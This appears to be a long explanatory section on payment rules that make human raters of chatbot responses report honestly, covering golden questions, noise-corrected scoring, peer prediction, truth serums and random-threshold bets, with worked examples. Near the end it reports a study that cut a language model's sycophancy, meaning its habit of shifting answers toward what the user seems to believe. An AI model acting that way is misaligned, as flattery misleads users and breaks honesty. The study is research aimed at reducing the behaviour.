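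Golden questions do even less for confidence reports. The company can score a stated probability against the answer key, which would give raters a reason to be honest on every pair if they couldn't tell which ones were golden. But the company chooses golden questions for their clear answers, so a rater who has studied a pair and still puts A at 0.60 can infer that it probably isn't golden and that her report will have almost no effect on her pay. The incentive to be honest therefore nearly disappears on close pairs, where a probability gives the developer the most information beyond a vote.

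A company also cannot make golden questions out of close pairs. Liu, Cai and colleagues give the example of two summaries of the history of the bed, neither clearly better than the other. An answer key for such a pair would record one person's taste. If a reward model chose the questions, the key may also repeat the model's mistakes, and a rater who notices a flaw the model missed loses her bonus.

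### Correcting for a noisy reference

A developer often knows which reference event it wants but can afford only a poor substitute. Suppose it wants the verdict of a five-person expert panel but can pay for only one junior checker. When the panel would prefer A, the checker picks B 20% of the time, and when the panel would prefer B, he picks A 10% of the time. If the developer scores raters against the checker, a rater who gives A a 0.60 chance with the panel expects the checker to pick A with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52, so her best report is 0.52. A rater certain that the panel would prefer A does best to report 0.80.

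Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, proposed a way to undo this distortion, which they adapted from machine-learning research on noisy labels. Write L(A) for the rater's ordinary loss if the panel prefers A, and L(B) for her loss if it prefers B. The company needs two new losses, M(A) for when the checker picks A and M(B) for when he picks B, that average out to the originals. If a is the checker's error rate when the panel would prefer A, and b is his error rate when it would prefer B, this requires

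(1 − a) × M(A) + a × M(B) = L(A)

b × M(A) + (1 − b) × M(B) = L(B)

Multiplying the first equation by (1 − b) and the second by a, then subtracting, removes M(B). The same approach removes M(A), and the solutions are

M(A) = [(1 − b) × L(A) − a × L(B)] / (1 − a − b)

M(B) = [(1 − a) × L(B) − b × L(A)] / (1 − a − b)

For a report of 0.60 under the quadratic rule, L(A) is 0.16 and L(B) is 0.36. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the formulas give M(A) = 0.072/0.7 = 0.1029 and M(B) = 0.272/0.7 = 0.3886. If the panel would prefer A, the rater's average corrected loss is 0.8 × 0.1029 + 0.2 × 0.3886 = 0.16. If the panel would prefer B, it is 0.1 × 0.1029 + 0.9 × 0.3886 = 0.36. Both equal her loss when scored against the panel itself.

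The correction makes honest reporting optimal again. The table shows the expected losses of a rater who believes the panel will prefer A with probability 0.60.

| Report | Corrected loss if checker picks A | Corrected loss if checker picks B | Expected loss, corrected | Expected loss, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.219 | 0.276 | 0.246 | 0.250 |
| 0.60 | 0.103 | 0.389 | 0.240 | 0.256 |
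| 0.90 | −0.219 | 0.924 | 0.330 | 0.394 |

Corrected losses can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and in this example they range from −0.29 to 1.29. A company that pays raters in chances to win a prize has to rescale this range to fit between 0 and 100%, which weakens the penalty for any misreport by about a third.

The correction also makes scores noisier. Liu, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, show that it multiplies the variance of a score by 1/(1 − a − b)². This factor is about 2 for this checker. It is 25 for a checker who is wrong 40% of the time in both directions, so the company would need 25 times as many scored pairs to rank its raters equally well. If the error rates add up to 1, the checker's answer carries no information about the panel's, and no correction exists.

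Some substitutes for the outcome need no correction. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes proxy scoring rules, which apply an ordinary scoring rule to a substitute. They work if the substitute is right on average. The vote of a random member of the public, counted as 1 for A and 0 otherwise, on average equals the share of the public that prefers A, so a company can score forecasts of that share against one such vote. The same vote is a biased substitute for the judgment of an expert panel.

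The company has to decide what counts as an error before it can calculate an error rate. A checker might disagree with a panel of doctors on 15% of pairs and with a panel of patients on 35%, so his error rate for "A is better" depends on which panel the company chooses. Once it has chosen, it can estimate the rates from pairs that both the panel and the checker have judged. Small estimation errors do little harm. If b is really 0.12 and the company uses 0.10, a rater who believes 0.60 scores best on average by reporting 0.61. Liu, Wang and Chen also estimate error rates from the raters' own reports. On 14 sets of human forecasts, they found that the resulting scores reflected the forecasters' true accuracy better than other methods that don't use the outcomes.

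Errors that the rater can predict are a more serious problem. Liu, Wang and Chen's proof that the corrected rule is strictly proper assumes that, once the true outcome is fixed, the checker's mistakes are unrelated to what the rater has noticed. Suppose a confident tone fools the checker, so that b rises from 0.10 to 0.40 when A is the more confident response. A rater who gives A a 0.60 chance with the panel and notices the tone now expects the checker to pick A with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. The company still corrects with the average rates, so she maximizes her expected score by reporting (0.64 − 0.10)/0.7, or 0.77, which overstates A's chances with the panel. The company could estimate separate error rates for confident-sounding responses, but it would first have to notice what fools the checker and then collect more panel verdicts.

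## Paying for votes by agreement with other raters

Peer prediction pays a rater according to how her report relates statistically to other raters' reports. Nobody needs to know the right answer, so a company can use this method without an expert panel, an answer key or a trusted checker.

The simplest form, output agreement, pays a rater $1 if her report matches that of a randomly chosen peer and nothing otherwise. A 2004 computer game used it to get strangers to label pictures. If a rater expects her peer to report honestly, she does best to report honestly too, as long as she thinks the peer is more likely to share her view than to hold the opposite one. The Maine expert from the previous section thinks most raters will choose Florida, so under output agreement she expects to earn more by voting against her own judgment.

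Even when the condition holds, honest reporting may not earn raters the most. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, give an example that fits a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. Two raters judge the same response, and each earns $1 if their ratings match. Both think it good 40% of the time, both think it bad 30% of the time, and they disagree the remaining 30%. If they report honestly, they match 70% of the time and each earn 70 cents on average. If both always press "good" without reading anything, they each earn $1.

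Paying raters for agreement can produce what economists call an uninformative equilibrium, in which the reports carry no information but no rater gains by changing only her own. Shnayder and colleagues cite a 2005 proof by Jurca and Faltings that when two raters give a yes-or-no report on a single item, any payment that makes honesty an equilibrium also allows an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. A bonus for agreement could therefore lead raters who would have been honest for a flat fee to report strategically. Experiments have produced different results on how often people reach the uninformative equilibrium.

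### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

In 2013 Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a repair that uses more than one item. Each rater judges several responses, and the company compares her report on one of them with two of the peer's reports:

pay = $1 if her report matches the peer's report on the same response − $1 if it matches the peer's report on a different response

The second term deducts pay for agreement that would have happened anyway. If a rater and her peer both always press "good", the deduction cancels the dollar she earns for agreeing, so she is paid nothing.

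| What both raters do | Match on the same response | Match on a different response | Average pay, output agreement | Average pay, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 70% | 50.5% | $0.70 | $0.195 |
| Always press "good" | 100% | 100% | $1.00 | $0 |
| Flip a coin | 50% | 50% | $0.50 | $0 |
| Report the opposite of what they think | 70% | 50.5% | $0.70 | $0.195 |

Raters now earn more by reporting honestly than by any other strategy except reversing every report, which pays the same. A company can detect reversal by checking a rater's reports on a few questions whose answers it already knows.

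The penalty also helps when all raters share some knowledge. In the earlier example, response A comes from the weaker model and wins only 20% of the time, and each rater's own reading is right 70% of the time. A rater whose reading favours A thinks a peer's reading favours A with probability 0.45, so under output agreement she earns more on average by voting for B. Across all such pairs, though, readings favour A only 38% of the time. With the penalty, voting for A earns her 0.45 − 0.38, or about 7 cents on average, and voting for B loses her about 7 cents, so she votes for the response her own reading favours.

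The proof assumes that the items are alike before raters evaluate them and unrelated to one another, and that raters care only about the payment. It also assumes that a rater's private information has the same form as her report, so she knows only whether she thinks the response is good or bad.

### Raters who know more than they report

A thumbs up doesn't show whether a rater found a response excellent or barely acceptable. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) models the rater's impression as a number. The company announces a cut-off, and raters give a thumbs up when their number is above it.

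In their main example, a reading is the response's quality plus the rater's own error. Both parts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The company sets the cut-off at 0.1 and pays by output agreement. A rater whose reading is 0.11 should press "good". But half of the variation in readings is error, so her best guess of the quality is 0.055, and she expects a peer's reading to centre there too. The peer's reading then has a standard deviation of 1.22, and it is above 0.1 with probability

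1 − Φ((0.1 − 0.055) / 1.22) ≈ 0.485

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. (The paper gives the figure as 0.48.) Pressing "bad" matches the peer slightly more often, so the honest report loses.

The older model doesn't capture this because it averages over everyone above the cut-off. A rater who knows only that her reading is above 0.1 gives a peer a 64% chance of being above it too, but a rater at 0.11 knows that she barely cleared it and would give a lower chance.

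Her gain from misreporting is about 3 cents on a $1 payment, and it doesn't go away once raters like her start misreporting. If everyone with readings just above 0.1 presses "bad", the cut-off rises, and raters just above the new one have the same reason to misreport. In this example the best reply to any cut-off is exactly twice that cut-off. Frongillo and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of raters adjust at a time, so the cut-off rises gradually until everybody presses "bad" for everything. A cut-off below zero gradually falls until everybody presses "good".

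Zero is the only cut-off that is an equilibrium, and it is unstable because the slightest error in setting it starts the drift. Since a company never knows the distribution of readings exactly, Frongillo and colleagues regard only stable equilibria as realistic. By that standard output agreement is useless here, although it passes the traditional analysis.

Adding the Dasgupta–Ghosh penalty reverses the direction of the drift.

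| Cut-off that peers use | Share of responses they mark "good" | Best reply, output agreement | Best reply, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 24% | 2.0 | 0.27 |

With the penalty, the cut-off returns to zero from any finite starting point, so the reports stay informative. But the company still doesn't get the cut-off it asked for. If it wanted raters to approve only the best quarter of responses, they would end up approving half. Frongillo and colleagues found that the cut-off also settles at zero under two more elaborate mechanisms, the determinant-based mutual information mechanism and the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which also asks raters to predict each other's reports.

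These results depend on how quality is distributed. When the distribution is skewed, the resting point shifts towards the longer tail. When responses fall into two well-separated groups, such as programs that either run or crash, even output agreement has a stable cut-off between the groups. A rater whose impression is slightly above the midpoint concludes that the response belongs to the upper group and expects most peers to have a higher impression of it. Agreement payments therefore suit questions whose answers have a natural gap, but are poorly suited to matters of degree. All these results come from proofs and simulations. Real raters would gain only a few cents near the cut-off, so their drift might be slow, or too weak to notice next to habit and goodwill.

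### Asking for a finer label and merging it

As a remedy, Frongillo and colleagues propose offering raters more labels than the company needs. Raters might choose among four labels from "bad" to "good", and the company would then merge these into two groups, dividing them wherever it wants.

The payment rule is Correlated Agreement, which Shnayder and colleagues introduced to extend the Dasgupta–Ghosh scheme to more than two labels. The company decides which pairs of labels count as a match. A rater earns $1 if her label matches the peer's label on the same response, and loses $1 if it matches the peer's label on a different response. Suppose identical and neighbouring labels both count as matches. With four labels, and error as large as the variation in quality, raters' cut-offs settle at about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. The company can then set its approval line at any of the three, which approves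 about 70%, 50% or 30% of responses.

If only identical labels count as matches and readings are this noisy, raters stop using some labels until only two remain, divided at zero. Three labels are sustainable when the variance in quality is at least 1.5 times the error variance, and four when it is at least 4 times. Counting neighbouring labels as matches fails with three labels, because the middle label then matches every label. A rater who chooses it always earns the dollar and always loses it, so no rater has a reason to use it.

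The company can choose among the points where raters' cut-offs settle, but it can't move those points, which depend on a distribution it doesn't know. The same is true of any graded label that a company pays for by agreement, even if the guidelines state the cut-offs.

### Three linked comparisons

The penalty in the multi-item repair also requires unrelated items, but comparisons can be related. A vote for A over B and a vote for B over C together suggest that A beats C. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) base the payment on this connection in *Carrot and Stick*.

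Their bonus-penalty mechanism links three votes on three responses, and each rater judges only one pair. Ruth compares A with B, Omar compares C with B, and Jill compares C with A. Ruth's pay depends on the other two votes:

| Ruth's vote | She gains $1 if | She loses $1 if |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | Omar prefers C to B | Jill prefers C to A |
| B over A | Omar prefers B to C | Jill prefers A to C |

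If Ruth thinks A is better than B, she has some reason to think that A is strong and B is weak. A weak B tends to lose to C, which earns her the bonus, and a strong A tends to beat C, which lets her avoid the penalty. Adding $1 to every payment keeps payments from falling below zero.

For example, suppose all six orderings of the three responses are equally likely. Raters pick the better of two adjacent responses 80% of the time, and the better of the best and worst responses 90% of the time. If Ruth sees A as better than B, there is a 60% chance that Omar prefers C to B and a 40% chance that Jill prefers C to A. An honest vote then earns Ruth 20 cents on average, and the opposite vote loses her 20 cents.

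The main assumption is strong stochastic transitivity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C more often than either of those. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models both satisfy it. The proof goes through the places where C could stand when A really is better than B:

- If C lies between them, it usually beats B and usually loses to A.
- If C is better than both, it beats B more often than it beats A.
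- If C is worse than both, it loses to A more often than it loses to B.

In every case C does better against B than against A. So when we average over all the possible qualities, weighted by how likely they are given Ruth's vote, Omar's vote is more likely than Jill's to agree with Ruth's. Chen, Feng and Yu also prove that no essentially different payment works for every set of three votes with this property.

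Ordinary transitivity, which only requires A to beat C more than half the time, isn't enough. Chen, Feng and Yu give an example in which raters pick the better of two neighbours in the ranking 90% of the time, but pick the best item over the worst only 60% of the time. The chance that Omar prefers C to B then falls to 45%, the chance that Jill prefers C to A rises to 55%, and an honest vote loses Ruth about 11 cents. Something like this could happen with chatbot answers if raters easily see small differences between similar responses but find very different responses hard to compare.

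The proof also requires that no response is the favourite before anyone reads it, and that raters are alike. Chen, Feng and Yu warn that the proof fails when preferences are polarised. In their example, some buyers want the newest phone technology and others want stability and a low price. A buyer of one type may gain by misreporting if their pay depends on the reports of two buyers of the other type. Political questions put to a chatbot could divide raters in the same way.

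No two raters have to judge the same pair, but the company has to collect votes on all three pairs in each triangle. Completing the triangles makes any list of pairs the company starts with at most six times longer.

### Tests on sushi and music data

Chen, Feng and Yu tested the payment on an existing survey in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They took 249 women of similar age and background, derived each woman's pairwise votes from her ranking, and calculated her average over 100 randomly drawn bonus-penalty payments. The average was positive for 76% of the women with their real votes, compared with about half when everyone's votes were random. With real votes, the share was 78.5% among all 5,000 people in the survey and ranged from 70% to 84% across the smaller groups. Among the 249 women, every set of three sushi satisfied ordinary transitivity but only 69% satisfied the strong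 form, so the payment worked despite some violation of its assumption.

The reward for honesty was small, however. Each payment in the test was −2, 0 or 2, and the average for real votes was 0.137. With random voting, the average over 100 payments has an expected value of zero and a standard deviation of 0.14, so even after 100 votes luck matters about as much as honesty. The people in the survey also ranked the sushi without any such payment, so the data show that it would have rewarded their answers, but not how people answer when they know about it.

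Chen, Feng and Yu used the music data to test a variant designed for social networks rather than comparisons. A person earns a bonus for agreeing with a friend and pays a penalty for agreeing with a non-friend. The data cover 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, and the question was whether each user listened to a given artist. For Lady Gaga, 76% of users had a positive payment and the average payment was 0.37. The average was 0.137 for the Beatles, and the incentive was weaker for less popular artists. The variant could matter for preference data if a company knows which raters have similar tastes, since it could then base the bonus on agreement with a like-minded rater.

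### Agreement on rankings

The 2024 proof still assumes that a rater's vote captures everything she knows about the pair. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen and colleagues (the same three researchers and Schoenebeck) drop that assumption. Each rater ranks several responses. For every pair of responses, she gains a point for each peer who orders them the same way and loses a point for each peer who orders them the opposite way. If she ranks A, B, C and a peer ranks A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, for a score of 1. The mechanism is named after the Kendall tau distance, which is the number of pairs in opposite order. With only two responses, the mechanism is output agreement on a vote.

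Paying for agreement works here because the researchers assume a condition they call Bayesian stochastic order consistency. Raters have no reason to expect any one response to be better than another before reading them, and the impressions they then form are more likely to put the responses in their true order than in that order with two responses swapped. Thurstone's model satisfies this condition, as does the version with Gumbel errors that yields Bradley–Terry, and raters may differ in accuracy. Error distributions that occasionally produce very large errors, such as the Cauchy, can violate it.

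Chen and colleagues prove from these assumptions that if a rater leans towards A at all, a peer is more likely than not to lean the same way. This holds whatever else she knows, including how large the difference seemed to her and what she thought of every other response. Even if she has detailed private scores and reports only an order, reporting that order honestly still pays her best.

When her peers are honest, a rater who reports honestly has at least as high a chance of reaching any given score as she would by reporting dishonestly. This is called first-order stochastic dominance. Honesty is therefore her best choice even if she is risk-averse or will be rehired only if she scores above some threshold. But it isn't a dominant strategy in the game-theoretic sense, which would require it to be best whatever the others do. If her peers all submit one fixed ranking, she does best to submit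 it too.

The proof turns a dishonest ranking into an honest one by repeatedly swapping neighbouring responses that are in the wrong order. Each swap affects the score on that pair only, and peers are more likely to agree with the corrected order, so each swap makes higher scores more likely.

The same guarantee covers a shortlist of the best few responses, or tiers such as accept, borderline and reject, if the company fixes how many responses go in each tier. Fixing the numbers also prevents the drift seen in ordinary labels, because a rater who must put exactly three of ten responses in the top tier doesn't set her own cut-off. When raters see different subsets, the company has to score each rater against one randomly drawn peer, because adding up scores against several peers of unequal accuracy can break the dominance. Every pair also needs at least two raters, so the data costs more than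 single votes.

Chen and colleagues simulated 25 raters ranking 30 items, 600 times. Honest rankings earned more than random ones across the whole range of scores, as the theorem predicts. With the sushi rankings, honest rankings did better over most of the range but not all of it. Shuffling a person's sushi ranking lowered her average score, and more shuffling lowered it further. In simulations with many items, the Kendall tau score also fell more sharply as a rater's errors grew, relative to its random variation, than the scores from the other mechanisms did. As in the earlier sushi test, nobody received these payments while ranking.

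### Would honest comparisons last?

The Kendall tau mechanism avoids the drift because a comparison has a natural cut-off. A rater's private information about a pair is the difference between her two readings, and her honest vote depends on whether that difference is above or below zero. If neither response is the favourite beforehand, the differences are symmetric around zero, which is the cut-off that does not drift under output agreement in the bell-curve example. A thumbs-up has no natural cut-off, since "good enough" could lie anywhere.

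The honest cut-off is again an equilibrium, but an unstable one. Chen and colleagues don't analyse how raters' behaviour changes over time, but the stability theorem of Frongillo and colleagues applies to the difference between two readings just as it does to a single reading.

Raters have trouble coordinating on a dishonest strategy, which protects this payment scheme in practice. If the company shuffles positions separately for each rater, raters can't coordinate by all choosing the response on the left. Chen and colleagues suggest both shuffling and rephrasing the responses. They prove that when raters can't coordinate on labels or positions, no strategy pays more than honesty, and the only other strategy that pays as much is for every rater to reverse every ranking.

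Shuffling doesn't hide a response's length. Suppose length is unrelated to quality, each reading again consists of equal parts quality and error, and raters slightly favour the longer response, voting for it unless the shorter one seems better by more than some margin.

| Margin that peers require | Share of votes for the longer response | Best margin in reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.2 |
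| 0.8 | 66% | 1.6 |
| 1.6 | 79% | 3.2 |
| 3.2 | 95% | 6.4 |

The margin doubles each time raters respond to one another. In this example, honest raters agree on two thirds of pairs, while raters who all choose the longer response agree on every pair. Careless raters would increase their margins fastest. If a rater's error variance is four times that of her peers, her best response to a margin of 0.1 is a margin of 0.5.

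If longer responses really are a little better on average, that alone can start the drift. A rater who slightly prefers the shorter response still expects most peers to have preferred the longer one, and does best by voting for it too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism works less well when raters can coordinate on something visible other than quality, such as the authors' institutions in peer review.

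The bonus-penalty payment has the same weakness, because length puts responses in a perfectly transitive order. If Ruth, Omar and Jill all vote for the longer response, each earns 33 cents on average, compared with 20 cents for honest votes in the worked case above.

A company that suspects raters of following a particular cue, such as length, can build that cue into the Dasgupta–Ghosh penalty. It would record each vote as "longer" or "shorter" instead of A or B, and subtract $1 when a rater's entry matches a peer's entry on an unrelated pair. Always choosing the longer response then earns nothing, and under the bell-curve assumptions a margin of 0.1 shrinks to 0.03 instead of doubling. If the company records only A and B with shuffled positions, the penalty is the same on average for either vote and doesn't affect the lean.

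The repair works only for cues the company has thought of. For other cues, the company needs information from outside the raters' reports, such as the random expert checks described in the previous section.

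## Report formats that recover a probability

Paying raters for agreement secures at best an honest vote, and the company has little control over the cut-off behind that vote. Expert-learning algorithms need more than this. The weighted-score update, which shifts influence from raters with large losses to raters with small ones, keeps its guarantee against raters' true beliefs under four conditions:

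- The company observes the event for every pair.
- Every rater reports a probability for that event.
- The company uses a proper loss that stays within fixed limits.
- Each rater wants the largest expected share of influence after the next event, and looks no further ahead.

A confidence report scored against a panel's verdict with the quadratic rule meets every condition that depends on the company. However, raters may not have an exact probability in mind, and they tend to move their answers towards 50% when they study the payments. Several other formats ask an easier question, and some still let the company work out a probability or a narrow range for it.

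A number between 0 and 1 can express a taste rather than a forecast. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that raters spread a probability distribution over the candidate answers to show how much they like each one. Costs attached to the reports keep raters honest, without reference to any later outcome. Because the reports express tastes, no event can show which rater was more accurate, so an expert-learning algorithm has no record of accuracy to weight raters by.

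### A vote with an option to skip

A "can't tell" button reveals whether a rater's confidence in her answer is above a cut-off. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) gives a payment rule for this button when the company knows the answers to only a few questions in a batch, called golden questions, and raters can't tell which ones they are. The company chooses a cut-off T and a starting amount. Each correct answer to a golden question multiplies the rater's pay by 1/T, each skip leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to the minimum, which can be zero.

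With a cut-off of 0.75, three golden questions and a maximum of 80 cents, the pay starts at 33.75 cents and rises to 45, 60 and 80 cents with successive correct answers. If a worker's confidence is p, answering multiplies her pay by p/0.75 on average. This is more than 1 exactly when p is above 0.75, so she answers then and skips otherwise. Shah and Zhou illustrate the scheme with a cut-off of one half, where each correct answer doubles the pay. If there are only two responses to choose from, a rater would never have a reason to skip at that cut-off, because her confidence in the likelier response is always at least one half.

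A company could instead add the payments, giving about 27 cents for each correct answer and 20 cents for each skip. Honest reporting would still maximize a worker's expected pay, but someone clicking at random would earn 40 cents on average, compared with 10 cents when the payments multiply. Shah and Zhou prove that their scheme is the only incentive-compatible one that pays the minimum to a worker who is wrong on every golden question she attempts.

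Multiplying makes the pay riskier. A rater who is 90% sure of each of three golden answers loses everything 27% of the time. Shah and Zhou expect this to average out for people who complete tens or hundreds of small tasks a day. But a rater who is certain she has already missed a golden question has no financial reason to be careful with the rest of the batch.

They tested the scheme on Mechanical Turk with nine tasks, from recognising images to transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers got a conventional form with a fixed payment per correct answer, 35 got the skip option, and 35 got a form with several confidence levels. Workers with the skip option or the confidence levels made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, at a similar total cost. Skipping leaves less data, so the researchers also took majority votes among 3 to 11 workers on the five multiple-choice tasks. The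 skip option lowered the error in most cases, often by half or more. But the form and the payment changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Every question also had a correct answer, such as whether a picture shows the Golden Gate Bridge, whereas most comparisons of chatbot responses have none.

### Confidence levels with announced cut-offs

The same multiplying scheme works for graded labels. The company announces the cut-offs and gives each level one factor for a right answer and another for a wrong one. With cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.8, Shah and Zhou's formulas allow the following factors:

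| Answer | Confidence it should express | Factor if right | Factor if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't tell" | below 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| "Fairly sure" | 0.6 to 0.8 | 1.29 | 0.57 |
| "Sure" | above 0.8 | 1.43 | 0 |

A rater whose confidence is 0.7 expects a factor of 1.07 from "fairly sure" and 1.00 from either of the other answers. Together with the choice of response, these answers divide beliefs at the same points as the five-level scale described earlier. Shah and Zhou prefer levels to exact numbers because psychologists have found that people are more comfortable with a few categories, and more consistent when they compare items than when they give numerical ratings.

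Golden questions are a poor way to pay for such labels on preference data, because they give a rater almost no reason to be honest about close pairs. If a panel judges the pairs, the company can avoid this problem by treating each label as the middle of its range and applying the quadratic loss to that number. If the ranges are equal, the rater then does best by choosing the label whose range contains their belief. The weighted-score update works as before. A skip option with a cut-off of two thirds gives three equal ranges, and rounding to the middle of the range then adds at most 0.028 to the expected loss per pair, compared with 0.01 for five levels.

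### A vote plus a forecast of the other votes

When nobody can judge the pairs, the company can ask each rater for two reports, her own vote and a forecast of how the other raters will vote. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed paying for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. A rater's score has two parts. The information score is

ln(share of raters who gave her answer / share the group predicted for it)

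where the predicted share is the geometric mean of all the forecasts. The prediction score applies the logarithmic rule to her forecast. It is zero if she forecasts the shares perfectly and negative otherwise.

The question about the US state closest to Africa shows why this helps a well-informed minority. Suppose 20% of raters vote for Maine, the correct answer, and 80% vote for Florida. Maine voters predict that 30% of raters will choose Maine, and Florida voters predict 10%. The geometric mean of all raters' predictions for Maine is about 12.5%. Maine is more common than predicted, so each Maine voter's information score is ln(0.20/0.125), or 0.47. Florida's predicted share is 86%, above its actual 80%, so its voters score −0.07. Paying for simple agreement would have favoured Florida. A related method, the surprisingly popular algorithm, which Prelec and colleagues published in 2017,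 also compares actual votes with predicted votes to choose an answer, and here it would pick Maine.

The scheme relies on raters treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A rater who holds a view expects it to be more common than raters who disagree with it do, so she expects the group to underestimate how common it is. Her best vote is therefore the honest one, provided the others are honest, everyone starts from the same beliefs and the group is large.

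Witkowski and Parkes (2012), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, show that under the original Bayesian Truth Serum a false vote can earn more than an honest one when the group is small. In their example, translated into votes, 80% of raters favour A on seven pairs in ten, and 10% favour A on the other three. A rater who favours A expects 76% of the others to vote for A, while a rater who favours B expects 34% to do so. For a rater who favours A in a very large group, an honest vote earns 0.19 and a false vote for B loses 0.24. With three raters, the honest vote loses 0.45 and the false one earns 0.30.

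The reversal comes from a small-sample correction that adds an imaginary vote for each side to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With three raters, the formula compares the forecasts with one real vote and the two imaginary ones, so the measured share can only be one third or two thirds. A rater who expects B to get 24% knows that its measured share will be at least 33%, so B will look surprisingly common whatever people think of it. Another problem with the logarithm is that a forecast of 0 or 1 can bring an unlimited loss.

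Their robust version uses the quadratic rule and works with three or more raters. To score Ruth's vote, the company takes Omar's forecast and moves it up if she voted for A and down if she voted for B. The size of the move is the distance from Omar's forecast to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The company then scores the adjusted number against Jill's vote. Suppose Omar forecast 0.34. A vote for A moves this to 0.68, and a vote for B moves it to 0. If Ruth favours A and knew that Omar favoured B, she would put the chance that Jill votes for A at 0.66, which is much closer to 0.68 than to 0. Averaged over all the cases, an honest vote earns 0.79 and a false one 0.66. Ruth also earns a quadratic score for her own forecast. Radanovic and Faltings (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, extended the method to more than two answers, which graded labels would need.

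Only the forecast is useful for expert learning. The company can score it against another rater's vote with a bounded proper rule, and *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) makes the same point about scoring forecasts of a group's average answer when the truth is unobservable. The resulting weights favour raters who predict other raters well, and they may not be the same people who predict an expert panel well. The vote still doesn't reveal a probability, and its payment depends on the other raters' honesty. Frongillo and colleagues showed that even under the robust version, the cut-off raters use when voting can move away from the one the company announced.

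The truth serum has recently been used without human raters. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used Prelec's score as a reward to reduce sycophancy, a language model's tendency to adapt its answers to what the user seems to believe. The model answered each true-or-false question several times, and with each answer it forecast how the whole set of answers would split. After training with the score, the model changed its answer under pressure 4% of the time, down from 23%. The robust version of the truth serum did not reduce sycophancy, although honest answers are an equilibrium under it too. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the extra reward for rarer answers produced the improvement, so the result is weak evidence for the honesty guarantee.

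### A bet against a random threshold

Economists have another way to elicit a probability, which Grether proposed in 1981 and Karni analysed formally in 2009. The company draws a number t uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and offers the rater two ways to win the same prize. She can bet that the panel will prefer A or take a lottery that wins with probability t.

If a rater believes the panel will prefer A with probability p, she expects a bet on A to win with probability p and the lottery to win with probability t. She does best to bet only when p is greater than the threshold t. A rater at 0.60 bets when the threshold is 0.35 and takes the lottery when it is 0.80. She doesn't have to state her probability, only decide whether it is above or below the threshold on the screen.

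To see what a dishonest rater loses, suppose she acts as if her probability were q, and so bets whenever t is below q. Thresholds below q come up with probability q, and she then wins with probability p, which contributes pq. Thresholds above q come up with probability 1 − q, and the lottery then wins with an average probability of (1 + q)/2, which contributes (1 − q²)/2. In total,

chance of winning = pq + (1 − q²)/2 = (1 + p²)/2 − (q − p)²/2

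Only the last term depends on q, and it is half the usual quadratic penalty. Acting on 0.70 instead of 0.60 lowers the chance of winning by half a percentage point, so the company needs a prize twice as large to match the binarized rule's incentive.

Because t is uniform, it falls below p with probability p. If the company records a bet as 1 and a lottery as 0, the record therefore averages to p, even though each answer is a single bit, like a vote. If everyone in a group gives A a probability of 0.60, all of them vote for A, but 60% bet on it. If one third give A a probability of 0.90 and two thirds give it 0.45, only 33% vote for A, but 60% still bet on it because the group's mean belief is still 0.60.

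Like the binarized rule, the method doesn't require raters to be neutral towards risk. According to *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, Karni assumes only that a person acts on definite probabilities and prefers a larger chance of the bigger reward. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, presents the method to participants as a list of 100 choices, each between a bet such as "$20 if the event occurs" and a lottery such as "a 35% chance of $20". (BDM is a similar method from 1964 for measuring what something is worth to a person.) The participant names the row where she would switch to the lottery, and the experimenter picks one row at random and pays her according to her choice there. If she lies about where she would switch, it affects her only when one of the rows she misreported is picked, and then she gets the option she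 likes less.

The laboratory evidence is mixed. Sun found more false reports once people learned how a random threshold determined their pay, while other researchers found the list more accurate than the binarized rule. Healy reports from his work with Brown that people misreported when they saw the whole list on one screen, but answered truthfully when the rows came separately and in random order. This result favours showing a single threshold. Experimenters rarely have time to ask 100 questions about one event, but a company with thousands of pairs could show one random threshold per pair and learn a rater's accuracy over the whole series.

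### Scoring a rater from single bets

The weighted-score update needs each rater's quadratic loss, which depends on a probability she hasn't stated. The company can estimate it from the bet. Let r be 1 if the panel prefers A and 0 if it prefers B. Let S be r if she bet and t if she took the lottery. Then

estimated loss = 1 + r − 2S

and the average of this estimate over all possible thresholds is exactly (p − r)². Take a rater who believes 0.45 when the panel prefers A. She bets 45% of the time, and her estimated loss is then 0. Otherwise the threshold lies between 0.45 and 1, and the estimate is 2 − 2t, which averages 0.55. The overall average is 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025, the loss she would have had for reporting 0.45.

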